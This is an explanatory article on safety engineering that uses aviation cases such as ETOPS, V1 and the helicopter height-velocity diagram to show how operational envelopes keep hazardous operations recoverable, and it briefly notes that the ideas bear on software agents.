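# Operational envelopes that keep high-risk actions recoverable

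## Hazards that cannot be removed, and what an operational envelope is

Manufacturers have made engine failure rare in twin-engine airliners, but they cannot rule it out, and an aircraft in the middle of an ocean cannot land immediately. Aviation regulators therefore allow these airliners over the ocean only on routes that stay within a set flying time of an airport where the crew could land with one engine working. This rule does not make engine failure less likely, but it keeps the crew within reach of a runway if an engine fails.

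An *operational envelope* is the set of conditions under which safety engineers permit an operation. These conditions may concern a machine's physical state, the place, the time, the people at the controls or the equipment on board. The envelope is meant to keep failures recoverable, which roughly means that after a failure someone still has the means and time to prevent serious harm. Aviation and the chemical industry have used this method for decades, and developers of driverless vehicles have adopted it. It now also matters for software agents built on language models. These programs act through tools such as file, database and payment interfaces, and they can do things that nobody can undo.

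### Loss, hazard and risk

Safety work starts with agreement on what counts as a *loss*. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) defines a loss as any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, whether or not anyone dies. One list she reproduces, for a spacecraft mission to an icy moon, includes deaths on Earth, contamination of the moon by organisms from Earth, and the deletion of scientific data before anyone could fully investigate it.

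A *hazard* is a condition or property that can lead to serious loss when combined with other circumstances. Leveson writes this almost as a sum, in which a hazard plus environmental conditions gives a loss. If a chemical plant releases a toxic cloud, the release is the hazard, and whether it causes a loss depends on the wind and on who lives nearby. A hazard is different from a failure. If an engine stops within easy reach of an open runway, it has failed, but there is fairly little danger. An aircraft that flies out of reach of every airport is in a hazardous state even while both engines are running well.

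Engineers disagree about how broadly to define "hazard". The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) includes any real or potential condition that could lead to death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. Leveson objects to definitions this broad because nearly every state of a useful system has some potential for harm. An aeroplane in flight would count as a hazard, for example, but the designer of an air traffic system can't keep aeroplanes on the ground. She would reserve the word for states that the system never needs to be in. In air traffic control, the hazard would be two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation.

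Both usages are useful for thinking about envelopes. The wide one fits hazards that nobody can remove, such as an engine that may stop. Because those hazards remain, an envelope forbids avoidable states, such as being too far from any airport, and the narrow usage fits these.

*Risk* combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. The Department of Defense sorts severity into four categories, the worst of which, "catastrophic", includes any death and any loss of $10 million or more. It sorts probability into six levels, from "frequent" to "eliminated", and uses a matrix to assign a risk level to each pair. A catastrophic mishap that is unlikely but possible in the life of an item rates as a serious risk. If engineers reduce the probability to "improbable", generally less than one in a million, the rating falls to medium, and only removing the hazard can lower it further.

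### The order of remedies

The same standard ranks the remedies for a hazard by how effective they are, best first:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a design or a material that does not have it.
2. Alter the design so that the mishap becomes less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as a relief valve on a pressure vessel, that interrupt the mishap or reduce its risk.
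4. Add detection and warning systems that alert people to the hazardous condition.
5. Put up signs, write procedures, train people and give them protective equipment.

The ranking reflects how much has to go right for each measure to work. A plant that holds no toxic chemical cannot release one, whereas an alarm helps only if the sensor works and somebody notices the alarm and responds correctly in time. The Department of Defense does not let engineers record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training, warnings or protective equipment, however extensive. Where the possible mishap is catastrophic or critical (the next category down), it says programs should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone.

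This is the order in the May 2012 text. The GlobalSpec catalogue lists a Change 1 to the standard from September 2023, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited revision E in a May 2026 supplement. Slides from 2024, hosted by the US defence industry association NDIA, report that a working group had counted 62 gaps in the standard and mention a possible revision F.

### Why a known hazard stays

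Engineers may fully understand a hazard and still be unable to remove it, sometimes because of physical limits that software cannot change. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on most commercial aircraft, instructs pilots to climb or descend away from another aircraft. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a later chapter of Leveson's book, lists the system's known limitations. One is that an aircraft's performance limits how large an escape manoeuvre the crew can safely fly, so some conflicts may have no successful resolution.

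Cost and usefulness also limit which hazards can be removed. The Department of Defense asks for the lowest acceptable risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", which implies that a program may know of a safer design and decline it. In TCAS, a more sensitive setting protects more airspace around the aircraft but also produces more unnecessary alerts. Leveson notes that the documented limitations of a finished system often include hazards that the design could not fully eliminate or control, and these are accepted risks. Under the military standard, an authority must sign for each known risk before people are exposed to it, and a representative of the users must formally concur for serious and high risks.

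Some hazards will persist for years even though everyone has agreed to repair them. The V-22 Osprey is a US military aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane. Metal impurities cause some of its gearbox parts to break up and shed chips into the gearbox, and some of those chips have led to failures (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix*). A gearbox failure in late 2023 brought down an Air Force Osprey off Japan and killed eight airmen. The remedy is to fit gears made from purer, "triple-melt" metal. The Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) gives June 2025 as the start of the retrofits and 2033 as the target for completing them, with a redesign of another gearbox part, the input quill assembly, due by 2034.

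The Osprey program has other long-standing risks besides the gearbox. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 28 serious and medium risks that were unresolved as of June 2025 and found that their median age was about nine years. Seventeen had been open for between six and fourteen years. People in the program told GAO that engineering solutions were costly and long-term, and that services with fleets of different sizes had difficulty agreeing on priorities.

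The services are flying the Osprey in the meantime. The Naval Air Systems Command reaffirmed in December 2025 that the aircraft was airworthy "under established controls". Its review, quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025), describes a healthy program as one that puts interim mitigations in place while pushing for lasting fixes. An operational envelope can be such an interim measure, though the Osprey's gearbox will need one for most of a decade, and twin-engine ocean crossings need one permanently.

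### What an envelope can restrict

The most familiar envelope is the flight envelope, which restricts an aircraft's physical state. It contains the combinations of speed and altitude at which the aircraft can fly safely, and its limits are the stall at low speed, a top speed, and a maximum altitude. The Flight Safety Foundation's concept note *Safety Envelopes and Operational Limits Assumptions* (2022) extends the idea to any quantity that matters for safety.

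An envelope can also limit where an action takes place. *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, a set of lecture notes (Leveson, 2006), gives the example of arming a missile only when it is near its target. Time limits can cap how long a dangerous condition lasts, how long a person stays on duty, or how long a part stays in service. According to NAVAIR, the services imposed a limit of this last kind on the Osprey's input quill assembly from 3 February 2023, which restricted flight on a subset of the fleet until mechanics replaced the part. The limit was as much about equipment as about time, since one Osprey could be restricted because of this component while another on the same ramp was not. Other limits reserve an operation for people with a given qualification or role.

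These dimensions interact, so an envelope is more than a list of separate maximums. A speed that is safe on a dry surface may be far too high on ice, and how far from an airport an operator can let an aircraft fly depends on the aircraft's speed on one engine. Anyone who sets a limit on only one quantity is tacitly assuming something about the others.

Many envelopes are written rules, which fall under the fifth remedy, procedures, but stronger remedies can also implement an envelope. Suppose a factory robot should move only when nobody is within reach. Managers can post a sign telling workers to keep out, which is the weakest remedy on the list, or install a buzzer to warn them, which is the next weakest. They can also install an *interlock*, a device that blocks an event while some condition holds. In Leveson's example, a light curtain or pressure-sensitive mat shuts the robot off when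 someone comes near. The permitted conditions are the same in each case, but the sign ranks fifth among the remedies and the interlock ranks third.

A limit can rank higher still. Leveson notes that manufacturers used to make nitroglycerine in large batches, and the material spent two hours in the reactor. They now use small continuous reactors, where it spends two minutes. The plant's design limits how long the hazard lasts, so no operator has to remember the limit. Only the top rank is out of reach, because an envelope by definition still permits the hazardous operation somewhere.

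An envelope's rank therefore depends on how it is enforced. The Department of Defense advises against relying on a written bulletin alone to protect a crew from a catastrophic hazard. A device is usually stronger, though Leveson warns that protective equipment adds complexity, which brings new errors and hazards. A written rule can also cover conditions that no sensor on the machine measures.

### The limit and the actual boundary

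Whoever sets a limit is estimating the point at which control is lost, and the estimate may be wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation distinguishes the actual boundary from the limit as people have written it or understand it. The *actual boundary*, which the Foundation calls the safety control envelope, is the line beyond which people can no longer reliably recover the situation. Its position doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and people sometimes learn it only in hindsight. An *operating limit* is the written or programmed line meant to keep the operation inside the actual boundary, and the *margin* is the distance between the two.

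The Foundation's example is an aircraft turning off a runway. A procedure may cap its taxi speed at 30 knots, and a crew may misremember the cap as 25 or 35. The speed at which the aircraft stops responding to steering is a different matter. It may be 20 knots in icing conditions. It may be 45 knots if the runway and taxiway are dry, the aircraft leaves by a rapid-exit taxiway (one built for faster turn-offs) and the pilot steers with the rudder pedals. These are illustrative figures and not measurements, but the subtraction is instructive:

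| Conditions | Actual boundary | Margin if the crew believes 25 kt | Margin under the 30-kt rule | Margin if the crew believes 35 kt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 20 kt | −5 kt | −10 kt | −15 kt |
| Dry rapid exit | 45 kt | +20 kt | +15 kt | +10 kt |

On ice, a crew taxiing at 28 knots is obeying the rule and has already lost the ability to steer. On the dry exit, a crew at 35 knots is breaking the rule and has 10 knots in hand. Compliance and safety have come apart in both directions, and the rule itself never changed. A negative margin is the dangerous case, because nothing in the crew's paperwork reveals it. (Limits and boundaries can part company in several other ways, some of them gradual.)

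The actual boundary also depends on what people can use to recover. Controllers who can see aircraft on surveillance can let them come much closer together than controllers who cannot, because they can detect and correct a conflict later. The Foundation's general point is that more capability to control a situation expands the region of safe operation. Losing equipment should therefore move the boundary inward, even though the written limit stays the same. Luck or a last mitigation may still prevent an accident after the boundary is crossed, but nobody should plan on either.

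### Neighbouring ideas

A *safety factor* is the ratio of the load a part can bear to the load its designers expect. It gives the part spare strength, whereas an envelope limits the conditions in which people use it. The two often work together, because the expected load is a guess about how people will operate the machine.

In a *fail-safe design*, the failure itself leads to a safe state. Air pressure holds a train's air brakes off, so if the line breaks, the brakes come on. This works only if a safe state exists. A nuclear plant can shut down, but an airliner over the ocean has no safe state to switch to, so its envelope has to keep an airport within reach. Restricting where a vehicle goes can also make it fail-safe. Early Apollo missions flew a path on which the spacecraft would coast back to Earth if its engines failed at the moment of entering lunar orbit.

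An *emergency plan* tells people what to do once something has gone wrong. An envelope applies earlier, to ensure that the plan can still work when the crew needs it. Leveson advises planners to consider marking a "point of no return", after which recovery is no longer possible or likely and the crew should just try to limit the damage. That point depends on how quickly the loss approaches and what the crew can do before it happens.

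## What makes a failure recoverable

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The crew landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five with serious injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*.

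Whether this failure was recoverable depends on whether the goal was to save the people or the aircraft. The crew saved the people but did not get the aircraft back to a runway, and by the time they understood what had happened, they probably couldn't have.

A state is *recoverable* if, after a given failure, the available means can still prevent the loss in the time that remains. Anyone who claims that a state is recoverable therefore has to specify the failure, the loss, the means and the time left. An airliner that stays within reach of an airport on one engine can recover from losing one engine, but not necessarily from losing both. The NTSB found that US Airways taught ditching with a checklist that assumed at least one engine was running, but US Airways Flight 1549 had lost thrust in both. The means include equipment, procedures, the skill of whoever is at the controls, and sometimes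 the surroundings, such as the wide, flat river beneath Flight 1549.

### The time budget

Once the failure, the loss and the means are fixed, the remaining question is time. Someone has to notice the failure, choose a response and put it into effect before the loss becomes unavoidable:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to loss*

The *time to loss* runs from the failure to the last moment at which a remedy could still work, which comes before the crash. A car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall already has a time to loss of zero because it can no longer stop in time. The time to act ends when the remedy takes hold, for example when the brakes engage. The time to loss already allows for the braking distance, so including the braking in the time to act would subtract it twice.

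On Flight 1549, the captain called for the checklist about 17 seconds after the bird strike. The checklist listed an average descent of 1,600 feet per minute at the best gliding speed, and a range of up to about 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height. US Airways instructors started their training for a double engine failure at 25,000 feet, which by those figures leaves more than 15 minutes of gliding. The trainees always got one engine running again, normally by 8,000 to 10,000 feet. From 3,000 feet, the same glide lasts less than two minutes and covers at most about 7.5 miles.

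The crew completed nine of the fifteen steps in the first part of the checklist and none of the other two parts, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. None of the A320 operators that the National Transportation Safety Board contacted trained crews for a failure of both engines at low altitude. The checklist offered a way to recover at 25,000 feet, but at low altitude it took longer to read than the time the crew had left.

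Investigators later had the situation recreated in Airbus's simulators in Toulouse. According to NTSB documents reported by CBS News, an aircraft that turned back immediately would have barely reached LaGuardia, but an immediate turn leaves out the time a crew needs to recognise a bird strike and decide what to do. Because every crew needs that time, the runway was not realistically within reach. The river was the better choice under the circumstances, according to the documents.

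Regulators sometimes write part of the time budget into law. An older version of an FAA rule on helicopter control does not let manufacturers assume that the pilot responds instantly to a power failure. In cruise, they must assume a delay of at least one second, or normal pilot reaction time if that is longer. Designers can also shorten the times in the budget. A good alarm cuts the time to detect a failure, and a decision made in advance, like those airline crews use for take-off, cuts the time to decide.

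### A rejected take-off

Before each take-off, the crew has a speed called V1. The US Code of Federal Regulations defines it as the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop and still stop within the calculated distance. It is also the lowest speed at which, after an engine failure, the pilot can continue the take-off and reach the required height. Because the crew knows V1 in advance, they don't have to weigh the options at 150 knots.

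A simplified calculation shows why a few knots matter. Suppose that an engine fails with 1,200 m of runway left. The aircraft rolls on at constant speed during a delay, and then the brakes slow it at a constant rate. The distance it needs is

*distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)*

At 75 m/s (about 146 knots), with a delay of 2 seconds and braking of 3 m/s², the aircraft rolls 150 m before the brakes take hold and about 940 m afterwards. The table gives this case and three variations, rounded to the nearest 10 m:

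| Speed | Delay | Braking | Distance needed | With 1,200 m left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m/s | 2 s | 3 m/s² | 1,090 m | stops |
| 80 m/s | 2 s | 3 m/s² | 1,230 m | overruns |
| 80 m/s | 1 s | 3 m/s² | 1,150 m | stops |
| 75 m/s | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² | 1,280 m | overruns |

A crew that takes 2 seconds to react can stop from 75 m/s, where braking must begin within 3.5 seconds. At 80 m/s, about 10 knots faster, braking must begin within about 1.7 seconds, so the same crew overruns. A modest loss of braking also turns a stop into an overrun, while a crew that reacts a second sooner can still stop from the higher speed.

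Real performance calculations also account for the fact that the aircraft is still accelerating when the engine fails and that braking force varies, but the regulations use the same basic elements. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) adds "a distance equivalent to 2 seconds at the V1" to the stopping distance, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) limits the braking force a manufacturer may assume on a wet runway.

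The second row of the table looks worse than it is because it treats braking as the only means of recovery. A separate operating rule for piston-engined airliners, in the eCFR (the online edition of the same code), requires the aircraft to be able to stop on the runway at any time until V1. If an engine fails after V1, the aircraft must be able to continue the take-off and reach a height of 50 feet before the end of the runway. At V1, flying therefore replaces braking as the means of recovery. If the runway is too short or the aircraft too heavy, the crew can neither stop nor fly away over a range of speeds, and the rule forbids the take-off.

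V1 can also be a limit with little margin. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the example of a rejected take-off at V1 on a runway with little stopping distance to spare, where the procedure's limit coincides with the edge of the safe region. The Foundation calls such a procedure efficient and considers it workable because engineers can calculate take-off performance very precisely. That reasoning doesn't justify using such a procedure in fields where engineers can't calculate performance that precisely.

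### The recoverable set

In the runway example, only speed and the distance left change. Mathematicians have generalised the same reasoning to any system whose motion they can describe mathematically. Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from the 1970s, centres on the set of states from which a system can keep satisfying its constraints. In 2005, Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin published an influential method for computing such sets, which treats the problem as a game between a controller and a disturbance. Researchers are still revising the theory, for instance in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026).

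The definition needs a few symbols:

- *x* is the state, meaning all the quantities that matter at one moment. On the runway these are speed and distance left.
- *L* is the loss set, the states that count as a loss. Here it is any state in which the aircraft reaches the end of the runway still moving.
- *S* is the set of safe states, here an aircraft standing still on the runway.
- *a* is the control, whatever the pilot or computer does from now on.
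- *b* is the disturbance, everything the controller does not choose, such as wind or another aircraft.

The *recoverable set* R is then

*R = { x : for every b there is an a that takes the system from x to S without entering L }*

R is the set of states from which, whatever the disturbance does, some control can still bring the system to safety and avoid the loss on the way. R depends on how the system moves after the failure, so a different failure gives a different R. Leveson's "point of no return" is the moment when the state leaves R.

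A guarantee that holds "for every b" has to hold against the worst possible disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which the disturbance can respond to the controller's move at every instant. Wind does not respond to the pilot in this way, but the guarantee still has to cover the worst possible wind. In the paper's example, two aircraft are in cruise, one acting as the controller and the other as the disturbance, and the loss set contains every state in which they are less than five miles apart. The states to avoid, which the paper calls the effective unsafe set, include those already in the loss set and those from which the second aircraft could force the pair into it despite the first one's best efforts.

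Engineers still have to decide how severe a disturbance to allow for. If they assume a wide enough range of winds, almost no state is recoverable, while a narrow range limits the guarantee to mild days. The mathematics doesn't determine the right range, so the quality of the result depends on how well the engineers choose it.

The length of time the calculation covers also matters. An airliner without engine power will stay in the air for the next minute, so a calculation that covered only that minute and checked only whether the aircraft stayed out of L would count it as safe. The definition above therefore also requires the aircraft to reach S.

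An envelope E has to be smaller than R, because nobody reacts instantly. Write δ for the whole delay before a remedy takes hold, and Reach(*x*, δ) for all the states that the failed system might pass through from *x* during that delay. The envelope is sound only if

*for every x in E, all of Reach(x, δ) lies in R*

On the runway, a state is in R if the distance left is at least the braking distance, speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate). At 80 m/s that is about 1,070 m, so an aircraft with 1,200 m left is in R. After two more seconds at that speed, it has 1,040 m left and is no longer in R. The first state was recoverable for a pilot who was already braking, but a sound envelope for a pilot who needs two seconds to start braking must exclude it. The Toulouse simulations found a similar effect of delay in the air. Operators therefore need a boundary that accounts for the delay.

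### Why engineers can rarely compute it

For two variables, the calculation is easy. The usual method lays a grid over all possible states and gives each grid point a number for how close the system would come to the loss set under the best control and the worst disturbance. A negative number means the system would enter the loss set. The computer starts at the loss set and works backwards in small time steps. The line where the number crosses zero is the edge of the region that the controller must avoid.

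The grid quickly becomes too large to compute as variables are added. With 100 grid points for each variable, two variables need 10,000 points and three need a million. An aircraft treated as a rigid body has twelve variables (three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation), which would need 10²⁴ points. In *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, Chen and Tomlin (2015) put the practical limit at around five variables. Faster computers help little because each new variable multiplies the work by a hundred.

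There are ways around this problem, but each has a drawback. If a system splits into parts that do not affect one another, Chen and Tomlin's method can solve each part and combine the results into the exact answer, but many systems do not split like that. A method called DeepReach uses a neural network to approximate the number at each state without a grid. The approximation may be wrong at the edge of R, where accuracy matters, so *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) aims to add formal guarantees to DeepReach's results. Engineers can also use a smaller region that they can prove lies inside R, which is the idea behind the barrier functions in some automatic monitors. The smaller region excludes some safe states, but it contains no unsafe ones if the model is right.

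R is unknown for most machines, so the formula is mainly useful as a checklist. People who use it have to name the loss, the disturbance and the delay, and a surprising number of safety claims omit at least one of these.

### The helicopter height-velocity diagram

Helicopter pilots have something close to a printed recoverable set for one failure, the loss of engine power. Test pilots found most of it through flight tests rather than computation.

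A helicopter without power can still land by *autorotation*. The pilot immediately lowers the collective, the lever that changes the pitch of all the rotor blades together. As the helicopter sinks, air flows up through the rotor and keeps it spinning. Near the ground, the pilot raises the lever again to use the rotor's stored energy for a soft landing. The FAA's *Helicopter Emergencies and Hazards* puts the length of a practice autorotation that ends with the engine taking over again at 23 seconds, with quick and precise control inputs in the last 5. It also reports that accident investigators have found that pilots did not make the first inputs in time in real power failures at cruising speed.

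To do this, a pilot needs height, speed or a combination of the two. The *height-velocity diagram* plots height against airspeed and shades the combinations to avoid. The FAA's *Helicopter Performance* reproduces one for the Robinson R44 II, a light single-engine helicopter, with two shaded areas. One covers slow flight at moderate heights, where the helicopter is too high to drop safely and too low to gain the speed it needs. The other covers fast flight close to the ground, where the pilot has almost no time to react.

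If a helicopter's engine fails while it is hovering at 3 feet, the pilot can cushion the landing with the energy already in the rotor. At 100 feet, the same failure probably ends in a crash. From high enough, the pilot can dive to gain speed and land normally. *Enter At Own Risk* (Engelsman, 1990) discusses a diagram in which that height is about 450 feet. A helicopter climbing straight up from the ground therefore leaves the recoverable set and later re-enters it. A simple height limit can't account for this, because the safest height for a given job might be either lower or higher.

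The FAA describes the diagram's shaded areas as those where, after an engine failure, the pilot may be unable to land *without damage*. This is milder than the common description of the diagram as a map of where an engine failure is fatal. Engelsman, a helicopter pilot, adds that the damage depends on how far into the shaded area the aircraft is, and may include injuries. An engine failure while taxiing just above five feet might only bend the landing gear.

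The two sources differ on how much to trust the line. According to the FAA, performance charts assume a pilot of average ability. Engelsman thinks the line reflects what "probably the best pilot in that particular machine" achieved after dozens or even hundreds of test landings, with no margin for error. He expects an ordinary pilot whose engine fails just inside the "safe" region to have an accident, and reports that instructors have unintentionally demonstrated this several times. His point that manufacturers want the shaded area as small as possible is persuasive, but he wrote in 1990 and gives no accident counts. A cautious pilot can accept both views by treating the line as a real limit measured for a very good pilot and staying well away from it.

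A plot of height against airspeed also leaves out weight and air density. The R44 II's curve for a density altitude of 8,500 feet (a measure of how thin the air is) holds only up to about 2,500 pounds, and the FAA says the values are unknown above the recommended weights. Current US law, in the eCFR's *Height-velocity envelope*, requires the manufacturer of a larger helicopter to establish the envelope for every approved combination of pressure altitude and temperature, and over a range of weights. Doing this by flight testing alone would take a great deal of dangerous flying. In an earlier programme, the FAA tested three helicopters at different weights and altitudes, partly to see whether analysis could replace most of that flying.

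Pilots may enter the shaded areas. The FAA tells them to weigh the risk against the value of the manoeuvre, and some work, such as carrying a load on a sling, may leave them no choice. For that case, Engelsman advises checking that the seat can absorb an impact, tightening the harness and perhaps wearing a helmet. These precautions assume a crash and are meant to make it survivable, but they don't help the pilot land the helicopter undamaged.

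### Reversible, compensable and survivable

People use several other terms as if they meant "recoverable", including "reversible". An action is *reversible* if someone can restore the previous state, but a failure can be recoverable even when nobody can do that. Suppose an engine destroys itself over the ocean and the crew flies to an airport on the remaining engine. The failed engine may be scrap, but the passengers land safely.

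A reversible action can also cause a failure that is not recoverable. Suppose a utility cuts the power to a hospital by mistake and restores it ten minutes later. The grid is back as it was, so the action was reversible. But a patient who depends on a machine with a five-minute battery may die before the power returns. Restoring the supply took longer than the time to loss, and it cannot undo a death. A backup generator that starts within seconds would have made the same power cut recoverable.

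Burning a sheet of scrap paper is irreversible but harmless, so irreversibility is a reason to restrict an action only when the action also causes some loss. It is still a good reason to check for losses before acting, because anyone who discovers one afterwards can't undo the action.

*Compensation* offsets an effect without restoring the previous state. It works best when the loss was financial. If an airline cancels a flight, a refund nearly makes up for the loss for some passengers, but not for one who missed a funeral. Recovery has to happen before the loss, while compensation comes after it, so a generous refund policy does not extend the time budget for recovery.

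A loss is *survivable* if the people involved can live through it. In the take-off example, to stop from 80 m/s the aircraft needs about 30 m more runway than it has, so it leaves the end at roughly 13 m/s, or 45 km/h. If the loss is defined as an overrun, the stop has failed, though quite possibly nobody is hurt. The Flight Safety Foundation has a separate region, outside the recovery space, for measures that soften such outcomes, including evacuation and the arresting beds beyond some runways.

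Whether a failure was recoverable depends on which losses count. The ditching of Flight 1549, which everyone survived, was a recovery if only deaths count, but not if losing the aircraft counts too. Either description is fair, but an operator should not be free to choose between them afterwards. A company that promised to keep its aircraft within reach of a runway changes that promise if it later calls a ditching a successful recovery because nobody died.

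### Does recoverability belong to the action or the situation?

The cases above suggest that recoverability depends on the circumstances as well as the action, so a manager can't sort every action into "safe to try" and "needs permission" once and for all. A double engine failure leaves a quarter of an hour at 25,000 feet, but only a minute or two near the ground. A hover is easy to recover from at 3 feet but not at 100. Braking sounds cautious, and it saves an aircraft below V1, but above V1 it may send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

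Whether an action is recoverable depends on the situation, even for actions that look unrecoverable anywhere because they destroy the means of recovery. Deleting a record is unrecoverable if it is the only copy, but takes an hour's work to undo if there is a tested backup. Any list that sorts software actions by how reversible they are therefore needs to state what it assumes about backups. Actions that destroy a means of recovery are still special because a later recovery might have needed it.

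The better argument for labelling actions is that nobody can recompute the recoverable set before every step, while a fixed rule is quick to apply and easy to check. That is a good reason to have such rules, but it makes them operating limits, which can be wrong in the same ways as any other limit. A label that ignores the situation has to be right for the worst situation where people will use it, so it will forbid a lot of harmless work. The alternative is to make the rule depend on part of the situation.

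Whether a crew should reject a take-off after an engine failure depends on V1, a speed calculated for that aircraft on that runway, rather than on a general rule. The crew stops if the engine fails before the aircraft reaches V1 and continues the take-off if it fails after.

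## Limits on where: staying within reach of a landing place

If an engine fails on a twin-engine airliner over an ocean, the fallback is to fly to an airport on the remaining engine, which can take hours. By then it is too late to pick a better route, so the airline has to limit *diversion time* in the flight plan. Diversion time is the flying time from a point on the route to an airport where the aircraft could land after a failure.

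Airlines have flown twin-engine aircraft across oceans under such a limit since the 1980s, with a good record. The US military put a similar limit on the V-22 Osprey in 2024, but it has worked less well because some gearbox failures leave the crew only seconds.

### The 60-minute rule and its extensions

In 1936, operators of twin piston-engine aircraft had to show US regulators that their routes had usable landing fields at least every 100 miles, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). In 1953, regulators switched from distance to time, requiring aircraft with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, flying with one engine stopped and no wind. They exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964 but still considered engines too unreliable to exempt twins.

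The 60-minute rule covers deserts and the Arctic as well as oceans. It remains the default for twin-engine airliners, and anything longer needs approval under a set of rules called ETOPS. The letters first referred to extended operations with twin-engine aircraft and now stand for "extended operations" in general. The FAA lengthened the permitted diversion time in steps:

| Year | Longest diversion time for twins | Where or when it applied |
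|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 60 minutes | Everywhere, without special approval |
| 1977 | 75 minutes | The Caribbean |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | Approved operators, with a possible 15 percent extension to 138 |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | Approved operators, over most of the world |
| 2000 | 207 minutes | The North Pacific, when weather or airport conditions ruled out 180 |
| 2007 | 240 minutes and beyond | Specified remote regions |

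An aircraft that cruises at 400 knots on one engine can fly up to 400 nautical miles from an airport under the 60-minute rule and up to 1,200 under a 180-minute approval. Tripling the time makes the area around each airport nine times larger, which is why 180-minute approvals opened nearly every ocean route. Flights beyond the 60-minute limit grew from fewer than 1,000 a month worldwide in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004 (FAA, 2007).

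Under the FAA's 2008 guidance, airlines approved for diversions longer than 180 minutes should still plan for 180 minutes or less wherever they can, because a longer diversion may be riskier. Routes also depend on diversion airports staying open. The US military abandoned Adak in the Aleutians and Wake Island in the Pacific, both of which had served as diversion airports. When such an airport closes, some routes fall outside the envelope even though the aircraft are unchanged.

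### What manufacturers and airlines must show

The FAA approves the combination of aircraft and engine first, then the airline that will fly it. The main measure for the aircraft is the *in-flight shutdown rate*, the number of engine shutdowns in flight divided by total engine-hours, averaged over 12 months across all such aircraft worldwide. The certification rule, as given in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, allows at most 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for approvals up to 120 minutes, 0.02 for approvals up to 180, and 0.01 beyond that. A manufacturer that meets only the 0.05 figure must also list the repairs and changes that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

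The engines in service must normally have run for at least 250,000 hours in total before the FAA makes this judgement. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, they would have only five shutdowns in that time, so the FAA also requires manufacturers to investigate every shutdown and usually to correct its cause.

With the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a way to approve an aircraft for flights far from a landing place before it has any service record. The manufacturer has to show that it has removed the design flaws of its earlier aircraft, and fly the new one on diversions of the maximum length, some on one engine. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline was normally expected to have a year's experience with the aircraft before flying up to 120 minutes from a landing place, and another year at that limit before flying up to 180.

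Besides the engines, the cargo hold's fire suppression system also has to last through a diversion. It can suppress a fire for only a limited time, so its capacity must cover the longest diversion plus 15 minutes, in case the crew has to wait or make a second approach. A 180-minute approval therefore requires 195 minutes of suppression. If any other important system would run out sooner, that system sets the limit, and the flight manual must state that the aircraft's actual maximum diversion time may be shorter than the approved one.

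A headwind can use up those 15 minutes. In the example above, a 50-knot headwind would lengthen a 1,200-mile diversion on one engine from 180 minutes to about 206. A crew with a cargo fire and both engines running would fly faster, perhaps at 480 knots, and arrive in about 167 minutes against the same headwind. The danger comes when a fire, a failed engine and a headwind occur on the same flight.

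If the shutdown rate of an aircraft type rises above its target, the FAA asks the manufacturers how they will lower the rate and can withdraw the type's approval with a legally binding order. If the shutdowns point to a systemic problem at one airline, the FAA can also shorten that airline's diversion time or revoke its approval.

The FAA says it will not do this to an airline based on the rate alone, and explains why with an example. A fleet of 100 twins, each flying 10 hours a day, accumulates 730,000 engine hours a year and could have seven shutdowns without exceeding 0.01 per 1,000 hours. A fleet of ten would exceed that rate with one shutdown and stay above it for a year.

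### The chance of losing both engines

A short calculation shows why the shutdown rate matters so much. Call the rate λ and the diversion time T. Either engine may fail first, so a first failure occurs at a rate of 2λ per flight hour. The other engine then has to run for T hours, and its chance of failing in that time is about λT. Multiplying the two gives

*chance of losing both engines, per flight hour ≈ 2λ × λT*

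| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Diversion time | Chance of losing both, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 hours | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.02 | 3 hours | 2.4 in a billion |
| 0.01 | 4 hours | 0.8 in a billion |

This is a simplification, not the FAA's own model. It is pessimistic in placing every failure at the point farthest from an airport, but optimistic in assuming that the remaining engine is no more likely to fail under a heavier load.

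The formula squares the rate but not the diversion time, so halving the rate would allow diversions four times as long at the same risk. If 1 in 100 million was acceptable for two-hour diversions, the formula would allow aircraft whose engines have a rate of 0.02 to fly 12.5 hours from an airport, but regulators stopped at three hours. On these figures, separate engine failures are no longer the main reason to stay near an airport.

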